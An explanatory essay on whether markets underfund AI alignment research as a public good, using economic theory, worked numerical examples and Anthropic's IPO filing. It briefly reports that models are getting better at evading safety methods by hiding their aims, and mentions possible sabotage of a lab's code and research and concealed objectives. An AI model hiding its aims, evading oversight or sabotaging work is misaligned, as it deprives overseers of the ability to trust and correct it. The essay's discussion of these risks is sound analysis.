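# AI alignment research as an underprovided public good

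## What public goods and externalities are, and where alignment research fits

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and on finding out whether they do. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, or labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. If the research prevents a catastrophe, nearly everyone who benefits will have paid nothing for it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and standard theory predicts that markets will supply too little of it. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of alignment research, and the question has become more pressing now that AI systems can do some of the research.

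Alignment research is part of safety research, which also includes tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards against misuse. Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on risk. Safety and capability research overlap in practice. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also advance capabilities, and that others need advanced capabilities to work.

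### Externalities, public goods and free riders

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that prices don't reflect. The traditional example is a factory smokestack. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that the factory's owner weighs the costs and profits of production but ignores the neighbors' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for the harm. Externalities can also benefit others. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door whether or not the orchard's owner buys honey, and a beekeeper who earns nothing from the apples will keep fewer hives than would be best for the two businesses combined.

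Sometimes the parties can settle an externality between themselves. A landlord might pay a polluter to emit less and recover the money in higher rents. Helbling lists what such bargains require: well-defined property rights, low negotiating costs, and no large gap in what the two sides know. A bargain between AI developers and the people an AI catastrophe would harm meets none of these conditions. There are billions of such people, none holds a legal right to a stated level of safety, and the developers know far more about their models than outsiders do.

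A public good is non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep other people from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning one person's use does not use it up. For example, if Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbor Sally from walking home by it, and her walk leaves him no less light. A bag of rice is both excludable and rival, which makes it a private good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* also covers goods with only one of the two properties. A film in a cinema is a club good, because the staff can turn people away but many can watch at once. Fish in the open sea are a common resource, because anyone can take them and they run out. These categories do not depend on whether a government supplies the good, and a good can move from one to another. Radio broadcasts were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had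 not paid.

Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a radio station would be worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally, and would cost 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob is therefore better off not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built, even though both would have gained by splitting the cost.

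Group size affects whether people will contribute to a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbors cannot, because each tries to leave the burden to the rest. Alignment research partly resembles both cases. The frontier developers are few enough to watch one another, but the people who would benefit from their work number far more than a thousand.

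A research spillover is the benefit that others, including competitors, get from research they did not pay for. If a bakery spends a month working out how to keep bread fresh for longer, the bakery across the street can buy a loaf, work out the method from it and avoid most of that month's work. Patents protect the inventor only partly, and Helbling notes that they work worst for basic research, where it is hard to define what anyone would own. However, a company may also do research mainly to take sales from its rivals, which can lead to too much research overall. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, judge from the empirical literature that spillovers are the larger effect, so research benefits society substantially more than it benefits the company that funds it. That evidence is about research and development in general, and long predates frontier AI.

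### Sorting what alignment research produces

Alignment research produces methods for training and controlling models, findings about how models behave, software tools, and evaluations, which are tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intended. If the research works, another output is a lower risk of catastrophe. These outputs fall into more than one economic category.

| Output | Can a developer keep rivals out? | Does one party's use reduce another's? | Closest category |
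|---|---|---|---|
| Published method or finding | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished method or finding | Yes, while the secret holds | No | Club good |
| Open-source tool | No | No | Public good |
| Published evaluation | No | Yes, over time | Common resource |
| Fix inside one company's model | Yes | Hardly | Club good; private as far as rivals are concerned |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |

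Published methods are the clearest case of a public good. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then pushes the system toward outputs that the second model scores highly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, cites RLHF as safety research that companies have refined extensively and that remains central to current systems. It contrasts such refinements with exploratory work, such as the search for designs with formally verifiable safety guarantees. According to the study, competing companies will probably neglect exploratory work most, because it has large upfront costs and its benefits tend to spill over more.

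An idea can be a public good even when the products that use it are private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the steam engine, whose idea is a public good although any particular engine is not. Suppose a developer discovers that its model flatters users and retrains it to stop. If the developer published its method, anyone could use it, but the developer would still own the retrained model and gain the customers who prefer it. This is one reason Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe alignment work as important commercially as well as for safety.

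Even here, some of the value goes to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several businesses that sell competing products based on it. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the gains from its safety work. Tsoy's analysis shows that a private motive for safety exists but can fall short. It covers everyday harms such as toxic output and misinformation, so it doesn't settle anything about catastrophes.

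Evaluations are unusual because they lose value over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a score, as a signal of a model's quality, which could mean its ability or its safety. An item's power to tell models apart is the product of two terms. The first is largest when the item's difficulty is at the limit of what the best models can do. The second is 1 − *z*, where *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or become something developers tune their models to pass. An item with *z* = 0.5 has half the power it would have at *z* = 0. Part of the loss comes from progress, as when models outgrew SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its release. The loss through *z* comes from use, which makes a published evaluation partly rival, since one developer's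 use can reduce its value to others. Keeping the items secret slows this loss, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good no matter who achieves it, even if all the methods used stay secret. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats safety research as adding to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model, so earlier knowledge protects for longer. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes a rate of learning at which a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, and nobody has measured anything like it. The labs share the risk in this model because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what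 all of them stood to gain.

It is less clear how far one developer can supply this good alone. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett and called the technical side of alignment a "single best effort" good, like asteroid defense, because one country's success protects everyone. Grace was considering a future in which governments lead AI development, and left racing between them out of this part of the argument. The asteroid comparison also fits the discovery of an alignment method better than its use, because a method makes safe only the systems whose developers apply it. Protection may then depend on the least careful lab able to cause a catastrophe, which is closer to what Barrett calls a "weakest link" good, such as disease eradication.

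### Two separate leaks

A developer that pays for alignment research therefore loses part of the return, because everyone benefits from the reduction in risk and rivals gain the knowledge. Both effects lead to too little research, but they have different causes. Jaffe and colleagues distinguished the two for clean technology. A polluter has little reason to want a cleaner process because others bear the harm, and an inventor has too little reason to develop one because others will copy it. They concluded that without public policy such technology is "doubly underprovided by markets".

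The risk externality and the knowledge spillover can each occur without the other. A developer with no competitors would lose no knowledge to rivals, but most of the people it protected from catastrophe would still be outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, which harms the victims but not the maker of the AI system. The knowledge spillover would exist even if no catastrophe were possible, because competitors would still have a commercial reason to copy a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully.

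The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. Consider a hypothetical research project that costs $10 million. The developer's extra profit is $6 million if rivals copy the result and $12 million if it stays secret. The expected cost of a catastrophe falls by $100 million if every lab uses the result, but by only $40 million if one lab does. Suppose the developer bears 2 percent of that cost. With copying, it gains 6 + 2 = $8 million, which is less than the project costs, so it does not start. With secrecy, it gains 12 + 0.8 = $12.8 million and goes ahead, but the expected cost of a catastrophe falls by $60 million less than it would if every lab used the result. Stronger secrecy or tighter patents would fix the spillover but cause this loss. A subsidy for published research would avoid the loss, and so would making the developer bear more of the harm. In this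 example, a developer that bears more than 10 percent of the catastrophe's cost gains more by giving the result away than by keeping it secret.

A lab that takes the shared risk seriously has a reason to help its competitors with safety that it doesn't have for helping them with capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Labs might cooperate like this because they worry about each other's accidents, or mainly because they worry about regulation or the industry's reputation. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how much of the risk they count as their own.

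### Why cheaper research reopens the question

Automated research labor means AI systems that propose, run and write up research with little human work. Alignment research has relied on scarce specialists, whom one lab can hire only at another's expense. If software can do much of their work, the price of a given finding falls, and a developer may find it worth paying for even if it captures only a small part of the benefit. If the radio station's cost fell from 150 to 80, for example, Bob would gain 20 by building it alone. He would still prefer Sally to pay, but the station would no longer depend on both of them contributing. Unlike a radio station, research always leaves more to do, so some of it could get done at a low price while a gap remains. It also needs computing power, which remains expensive, and someone to check the results. The same systems can also do capability research. Gan's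 model of racing labs is calibrated on the assumption that AI assistance makes capability research ten times as fast over the period studied, while the yield of safety research stays constant. Much of the disagreement is about whether something like this is true.

Four views of what developers will do are in play:

- Developers will do too little alignment research, because most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it.
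- Developers gain enough from aligned models, through sales and through their own stake in avoiding a catastrophe, to pay for the research themselves.
- Automated research will become so cheap that even a developer that counts only a small share of the benefit will do nearly as much as society would want.
- Automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, so that the danger grows faster than the knowledge needed to contain it.

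## The view that developers will do too little alignment research

The argument that developers will underfund alignment research applies even if every lab is careful and honest, knows the risk exactly, and spends whatever is best for itself. It is based on a rule for how much of a public good a society should buy and an explanation of why companies underfund research.

### How much of a public good is enough

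People buy a private good such as rice until another bag is worth no more to them than its price. One more unit of a public good, by contrast, benefits everyone at once. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out that a public good should therefore be produced until the total of what each person would give up for one more unit has fallen to the unit's cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis when the taxes that pay for the good don't distort the economy.

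For example, suppose streetlights cost 60 each. Bob and Sally each value the first light at 100, the second at 50 and the third at 20. Together they value the lights at 200, 100 and 40, so their street should have two. But if Bob buys one, neither of them will pay 60 for a second light that is worth only 50 to each. More neighbors would raise the number of lights the street should have, but not the number Bob is willing to buy. Similarly, the total value of alignment research includes its value to everyone a catastrophe would harm, but a lab acting in its own interest counts only the value to itself.

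### Why companies underfund research

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why competitive markets put too little money into research. Richard Nelson had made a similar argument about basic science in 1959.

One reason is that research is risky. Nobody can predict a project's results, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

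Spillovers are another reason. Using a discovery reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Selling the discovery is hard too, because a buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. To show why patents can't solve this, Arrow imagines someone discovering that a metal resists heat. An inventor who tests chemically related metals has used that discovery and in principle owes something for it, but no workable patent law could track all such debts. Alignment research has the same problem. If a lab showed that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their mistakes, its rivals could avoid that training.

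The third reason is that knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it. Society does best if everyone can use existing knowledge for free, but then the company that paid to produce it earns nothing from selling it. If the company charges, some people who would have benefited go without.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest for basic research, which is mostly useful for doing more research. He also found a bias against major inventions, even when inventors can collect royalties from every user. If an invention cuts production costs slightly, the inventor can take the whole saving as a royalty. If it cuts them drastically, the inventor makes more money by letting the price fall, so some of the benefit goes to customers. Arrow concluded that the government, or another body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance research.

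This argument has held up fairly well. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) noted serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but judged that the evidence still favored the presumption that markets alone provide too little research. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of what he had written in the 1950s, but had come to think it simplistic to explain university research purely as a response to market failure. He also no longer believed that basic research ignores practical uses. Many scientists start from a puzzle about why some technology works, and Nelson cites computer science as a field organized around practical problems. Alignment researchers often start from a fault in a product, so companies may have more reason to fund their basic research than Arrow's argument suggests.

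### An example with three labs

The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the loss a lab counts as its own, as the following example with made-up numbers shows.

Let *h* be the probability of catastrophe without any safety research, *L* the total cost of a catastrophe, *S* the amount of safety knowledge, and *c* the cost of one unit of it. The remaining risk is *h*·e^(−*S*), so each unit of knowledge removes about 63 percent of the risk that is left. Gan's model of racing labs uses the same form. In this example, *h* is 10 percent, *L* is $100 trillion and *c* is $10 billion. Labs A, B and C bear 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percent of the loss, though the true shares are disputed. Anything one lab learns protects everyone.

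A lab that bears a fraction φ of the loss faces a total expected cost of

φ·*h*·*L*·e^(−*S*) + *c*·*S*.

This is lowest when the benefit of a little more knowledge equals its cost, that is, when φ·*h*·*L*·e^(−*S*) = *c*. Since *h*·*L* is $10 trillion, or 1,000 times *c*, the lab stops at *S* = ln(1000φ).

Lab A therefore stops at ln 5 units of knowledge, having spent $16.1 billion, and the remaining risk is 2 percent. Further knowledge would cost $10 billion per unit and be worth $10 billion per unit to A, $6 billion to B and $4 billion to C, so B and C pay nothing. If B contributed $3 billion, A would spend $3 billion less and the risk would stay at 2 percent.

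The three labs could do better by making a deal. Another $6.9 billion of research would halve the risk and save them $10 billion in expected losses. A would get only $5 billion of that saving, so it won't pay for the research alone.

| Who decides | Share of the loss counted | Stops at *S* = | Spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 0.5% | ln 5 | $16.1 billion | 2% | $2 trillion |
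| The three labs together | 1% | ln 10 | $23.0 billion | 1% | $1 trillion |
| Society | 100% | ln 1000 | $69.1 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |

The bottom row applies Samuelson's condition. Society would spend about four times as much as Lab A and end up with a risk 200 times lower. Free riding among the labs explains only a factor of two. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the 99 percent of the loss that falls on people outside the labs, so even perfect coordination between labs would leave a risk of 1 percent in the example. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, a benefit the example leaves out because it doesn't include a race.

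The example also assumes that every $10 billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If alignment research gets harder as it goes on, society should stop earlier and the gap is smaller. Research could instead become more productive. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) describes a theory of economic growth in which each new idea can combine with all the earlier ones, so the return to research can rise as knowledge accumulates. Nobody has measured whether the return to alignment research rises or falls. The result also depends on *c*, which automated research could lower.

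The prediction that only one lab will fund alignment research is too extreme to take literally. It follows from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which shows that when contributions add up and each party's costs rise in proportion to its effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and always does less than would be best for the group. But several frontier developers fund alignment research, partly because it improves their products. Harrison and Hirshleifer also point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that people free ride less than the theory predicts.

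### Who applies the argument to AI

Blomquist and colleagues apply the argument to governments as well as companies, since a state may hold back on safety if it fears that its rivals will spend the same resources on offensive capabilities. They also discuss an exception that the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", which gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever anyone else does. Great powers might be such a group. In the three-lab example, a government whose citizens bore a quarter of the loss would continue research by itself until the total reached ln 250, leaving a risk of 0.04 percent.

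Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how large the shortfall is. They worry that calling AI safety a global public good could backfire. Companies might invest less if they expect to bear the costs and then have to share their advances, and the leading developers might face less pressure if safety becomes everyone's responsibility.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat weak incentives for safety as a market failure, but say only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Liability could make developers pay for more of the harm, which would raise φ, but it is unclear how well existing law would do this. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and several companies may share responsibility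 for one system. However, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which a simple free-rider model wouldn't predict. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about how well these measures work in the long term.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most detailed case about research itself. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets, and AI safety research produces mostly intangible ones. The upfront costs of this research are also harder to recover in a competitive market. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and would add $1 of profit per customer. A monopolist with 150 million customers would fund it. If three labs had 50 million customers each, none would, even though the customers would benefit just as much.

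The paper accepts that companies fund safety work that customers notice. A lab that stopped its models from stating falsehoods would have a large competitive advantage, so labs work hard on that problem. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reliable advantage. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites reports that labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. It also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question gave biased AI as one example of a safety problem, about as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". The paper infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected.

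This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The survey measures what researchers want, which may differ from what Samuelson's condition requires, and a company can close one team and fund similar work in another. The author also works for a company that insures AI risks, and the paper favors compulsory insurance.

Gan adds competition for commercial leadership to the argument. Each lab in Gan's model ignores most of the danger its own speed creates and gains by arriving before its rivals. Gan compares racing labs with labs that follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. If development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, competition explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk between the two groups, and the ignored danger explains the rest. If the chance is 25 percent, competition explains 44 percent. These figures average over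 the order in which Gan removes the two causes. The model holds safety effort fixed, so it covers how fast labs go, not how much safety research they fund. Still, it suggests that a lab could bear a good part of the risk and go too fast anyway.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

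### Methods that one lab can find and care that every lab must take

One objection to the underfunding argument is that it treats all public goods alike. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared goods whose supply depends on contributions in different ways, and Varian illustrates them with a city's defenses. If the city's safety depends on the strength of a single wall, everyone's work adds up (total effort). If attackers can climb over the lowest part of the wall, only the least effort counts (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the greatest effort counts (best shot).

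Barrett's classification, which Grace applied to AI, covers these cases and adds mutual restraint, where countries must all refrain from something, and coordination on a common standard. Barrett expects countries to supply a best-shot good such as asteroid defense, because at least one country probably gains enough to pay for it alone. Grace therefore expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical side of alignment if they weren't racing. Avoiding a race is harder because it takes mutual restraint. Blomquist and colleagues likewise treat a breakthrough in formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has some property, as a best-shot good. They treat basic safety measures and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone.

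The three-lab example already assumes a favorable case for alignment research, in which one lab's discovery protects everyone. Too little research still gets done because Lab A bears only 0.5 percent of the loss, whereas a country facing an asteroid might bear a far larger share.

Suppose instead that each lab must pay for its own care, at the same $10 billion per unit, and that the risk depends on the least careful lab. Lab C stops at ln 2 units. A and B gain nothing by going further, so the risk stays at 5 percent. The labs spend $20.8 billion in total, more than Lab A spent on research in the original example, yet the risk is higher. Even this outcome requires some trust, because A and B would have no reason to take any care if they expected C to take none. A new lab that bore less than 0.1 percent of the loss would spend nothing on care, and the risk would return to 10 percent. In the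 original example, the same newcomer would not change the risk, because Lab A would still pay for the research.

A method that one lab can find for everyone is therefore easier to supply than care that every lab must take. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's conclusion, which Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed in experiments, that free riding should be least severe for weakest-link goods and most severe for best-shot goods, because less free riding doesn't necessarily mean less risk. A lab that cuts back on care can't rely on the others to make up for it, so it has less opportunity to free ride, but the group still gets only as much protection as its least motivated member is willing to provide.

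Varian shows that if the contributors to a weakest-link good are identical, they can reach the level that is best for the group without any agreement. However, that calculation leaves out everyone who isn't a contributor. If the three labs each bore a third of a percent of the loss, they would stop at a risk of 3 percent, which would be best for the labs but 100 times the risk that would be best for society.

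## The view that developers gain enough from it to pay for it themselves

The three labs in the previous examples gain only a lower risk of catastrophe from alignment research. Real labs also sell access to their models, and customers prefer a model that does what they ask. If alignment research improves the product enough, labs will pay for it even when they ignore the benefit to everyone else.

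### Joint products

Joint products are two outputs of the same activity. *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (Cornes and Sandler, 1994) analyzes activities that people pay for privately but that also produce a public good. Suppose Bob puts a floodlight over his driveway so he can find his keys. The light also reaches the pavement, which helps Sally walk home. Bob doesn't need Sally's money, because lighting the driveway was worth the price to him.

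Free riding is also less attractive than it was with the streetlight. If Sally bought a floodlight, it might light the pavement for Bob but not his driveway. Cornes and Sandler show that one party's contribution can even lead another to contribute more. In the three-lab example, Lab A cut its spending by a dollar for every dollar that Lab B contributed. But suppose fewer accidents at Lab B made businesses more willing to use AI in general. A reliable model would then earn Lab A more, so it might increase its research.

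The three-lab example can include a private benefit. Suppose labs buy research in whole units, which still cost $10 billion each. Before that cost, a lab's first unit now also adds $12 billion to its profit from sales, its second adds $6 billion, and later units add nothing. The first unit earns more than it costs, so each lab buys one, whatever the others do. If the labs learn different things and share them, the risk falls to 0.5 percent, compared with 2 percent when only Lab A paid.

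No lab buys a second unit, because even Lab A would gain only $6 billion in profit and about $1.6 billion in avoided losses from it. Society would want at least four more. The labs' customers probably have similar complaints, so the labs might also all learn the same thing, and their first three units would then produce only one unit of knowledge.

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on products over safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices wants the agent to pay the right people.

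### A model of who pays for everyday safety

Often the developer's customer is another business, which uses the model to serve its own customers. Tsoy gives the example of several competing travel agencies that use one developer's model as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, which damages an agency's reputation. The developer bears none of this damage directly. Tsoy assumes that events happen in this order:

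1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*. Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the cost of errors at the baseline level of training, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces errors. If *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of errors.

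A safer model is worth more to an agency, so the developer can charge more for it. With a flat subscription, the developer receives a fixed fraction of what the agency gains from using the model. Tsoy calls this fraction the developer's bargaining power. If the developer charges by usage instead, it receives less, because the fee raises the agency's cost per sale and puts the agency at a disadvantage against rivals. Either way, the developer has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the chatbot's mistakes. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer would change only the fees, because the developer would pass the cost on.

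The developer may still invest too little. Suppose a round of safety training costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five agencies, leaving aside competition between them. If the developer's bargaining power lets it collect 40 percent of the $50 million gain, it gets $20 million, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the other $10 million, but each bargains alone, after the developer has made its decision. They are in the same position as Bob and Sally with the radio station.

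The developer's training can also replace the agencies' own. If an agency wants 100 units of effective training, it adds 40 when the developer supplies 60, and 20 when the developer supplies 80. The chatbot is equally safe in both cases, and the developer's extra work only saves the agency money. The chatbot gets safer only if the developer supplies more than 100 units.

The agencies, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. If there are five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains $2.33 for every dollar the industry gains, because the other four together lose $1.33. If *β* is 1, each agency aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would be best for the industry.

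If travelers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services also count, the five agencies invest slightly less than would be best for society, while eight agencies would invest slightly more. This comparison leaves out the direct harm that a chatbot's mistakes do to travelers, which Tsoy considers separately.

Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risk and covers only errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data. The developer's motive also depends on errors costing its customers money. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer or the agencies, so no fee would reflect their losses.

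### The "race to the top"

The "race to the top" argument extends the commercial motive from one lab to the whole industry. A lab that cares about safety builds models as capable as its rivals' and adopts stricter standards. If it succeeds, rivals copy the standards to avoid losing customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators. Anthropic's founders hoped to raise other labs' standards this way. If the argument is right, this competition helps most with precautions that every lab must take, because even the least careful lab would have a reason to improve.

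But the leader profits from a standard only until rivals match it. Suppose a standard costs $60 million to develop and earns the leader an extra $10 million a month until then. If rivals take a year to catch up, the leader makes a net $60 million. If they take three months, it loses $30 million. Fast copying is good for safety but reduces the reward for going first. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to publish its standards but keep the methods behind them secret. A lab that valued its rivals' safety might accept the loss, but its motive would not be commercial.

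It is hard to tell whether the race is happening. Rival labs have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics*, an essay updated in August 2026, includes the objection that shared regulatory pressure could also explain this. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that labs copied a leader.

Some standards also lose the leader business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic has warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.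 Although the dispute is about how customers may use the models, not about alignment research, rivals have little commercial reason to copy a standard that loses customers.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, made public on October 26, 2026 for its planned stock offering, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows the company to fund safety work that doesn't pay for itself, but it isn't a claim that safety helps sell its products.

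Customer figures give some support to the commercial argument. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, so they could cut their spending almost immediately if an agent deleted one of their databases. Anthropic also has to justify premium prices as cheaper models improve, and reliability is one way to do so.

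Customers who can leave at any time punish failures quickly, but they also limit what a developer can charge for preventing them. Tsoy argues that competition between developers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, but only if customers find it hard to switch. Otherwise, developers would compete on price until they earned nothing from serving customers.

Anthropic is also a major user of its own models. According to the passages Nolan quotes, the models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned behavior could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Such a lab would suffer much of the harm from sabotage, so it has a selfish reason to look for faults that no customer would notice. This seems a better argument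 for private funding than customer demand does, because it applies to some of the failures that alignment researchers worry about most.

Other parts of the prospectus show safety conflicting with revenue. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which means querying a model an immense number of times to train another one. Stricter enforcement would protect Anthropic from imitators but reduce its revenue at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company's position on safety could attract political backlash.

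Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares would probably do this whatever its intentions, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. This fits a race to the top only for standards that a lab can adopt alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

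### Failures that customers cannot see

Customers reward a developer for fixing problems that the customers can detect. Suppose a business tries two models on 1,000 tasks. If one fails on 1 task in 50 and the other on 1 in 100, the business will see about 20 failures from the first and 10 from the second, and it can pay more for the better model. If the models fail dangerously on 1 task in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the business will almost certainly see no such failures from either. The developer handles far more tasks and might notice the difference, but would have trouble proving the improvement to a customer.

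Some failures are hard even for the developer to see. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models are getting better at evading some safety methods, for example by hiding what they are trying to do, and that this may make their alignment harder to measure. Customers can't tell a model with a hidden fault from one without it, so both earn the same revenue until the fault causes damage.

Anthropic's prospectus has a similar gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts what AI could cost its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. For example, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. These omissions suggest that the company doesn't expect such harms to affect its profits much. They don't show that it ignores them, because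 a prospectus exists to warn investors.

Joint products therefore change which research a lab does as well as how much. Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. One stops a model from flattering its users, which adds $15 million to profit and cuts the expected cost of a catastrophe by $20 million. The other detects concealed objectives, which adds $1 million to profit and cuts that expected cost by $500 million. A lab that bears 0.5 percent of the cost of a catastrophe gains $15.1 million from the first project and $3.5 million from the second, so it funds only the first. The second is worth far more to society, but the lab would have to bear at least 1.8 percent of the cost of a catastrophe to fund it.

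Nobody has measured how strong the commercial motive is for each kind of alignment work, but the arguments above suggest a rough ordering:

| Kind of work | Who would notice a failure? | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions; avoiding false or flattering answers | Customers, quickly | Strong |
| Keeping agents within their permissions | Customers, when something breaks | Strong |
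| Preventing sabotage of a lab's own code and research | The lab, if it looks | Moderate |
| Detecting concealed objectives | Perhaps nobody until harm occurs | Weak, unless the lab relies on the model itself |
| Controlling systems far more capable than today's | Nobody yet | Weak until such systems are close to sale |

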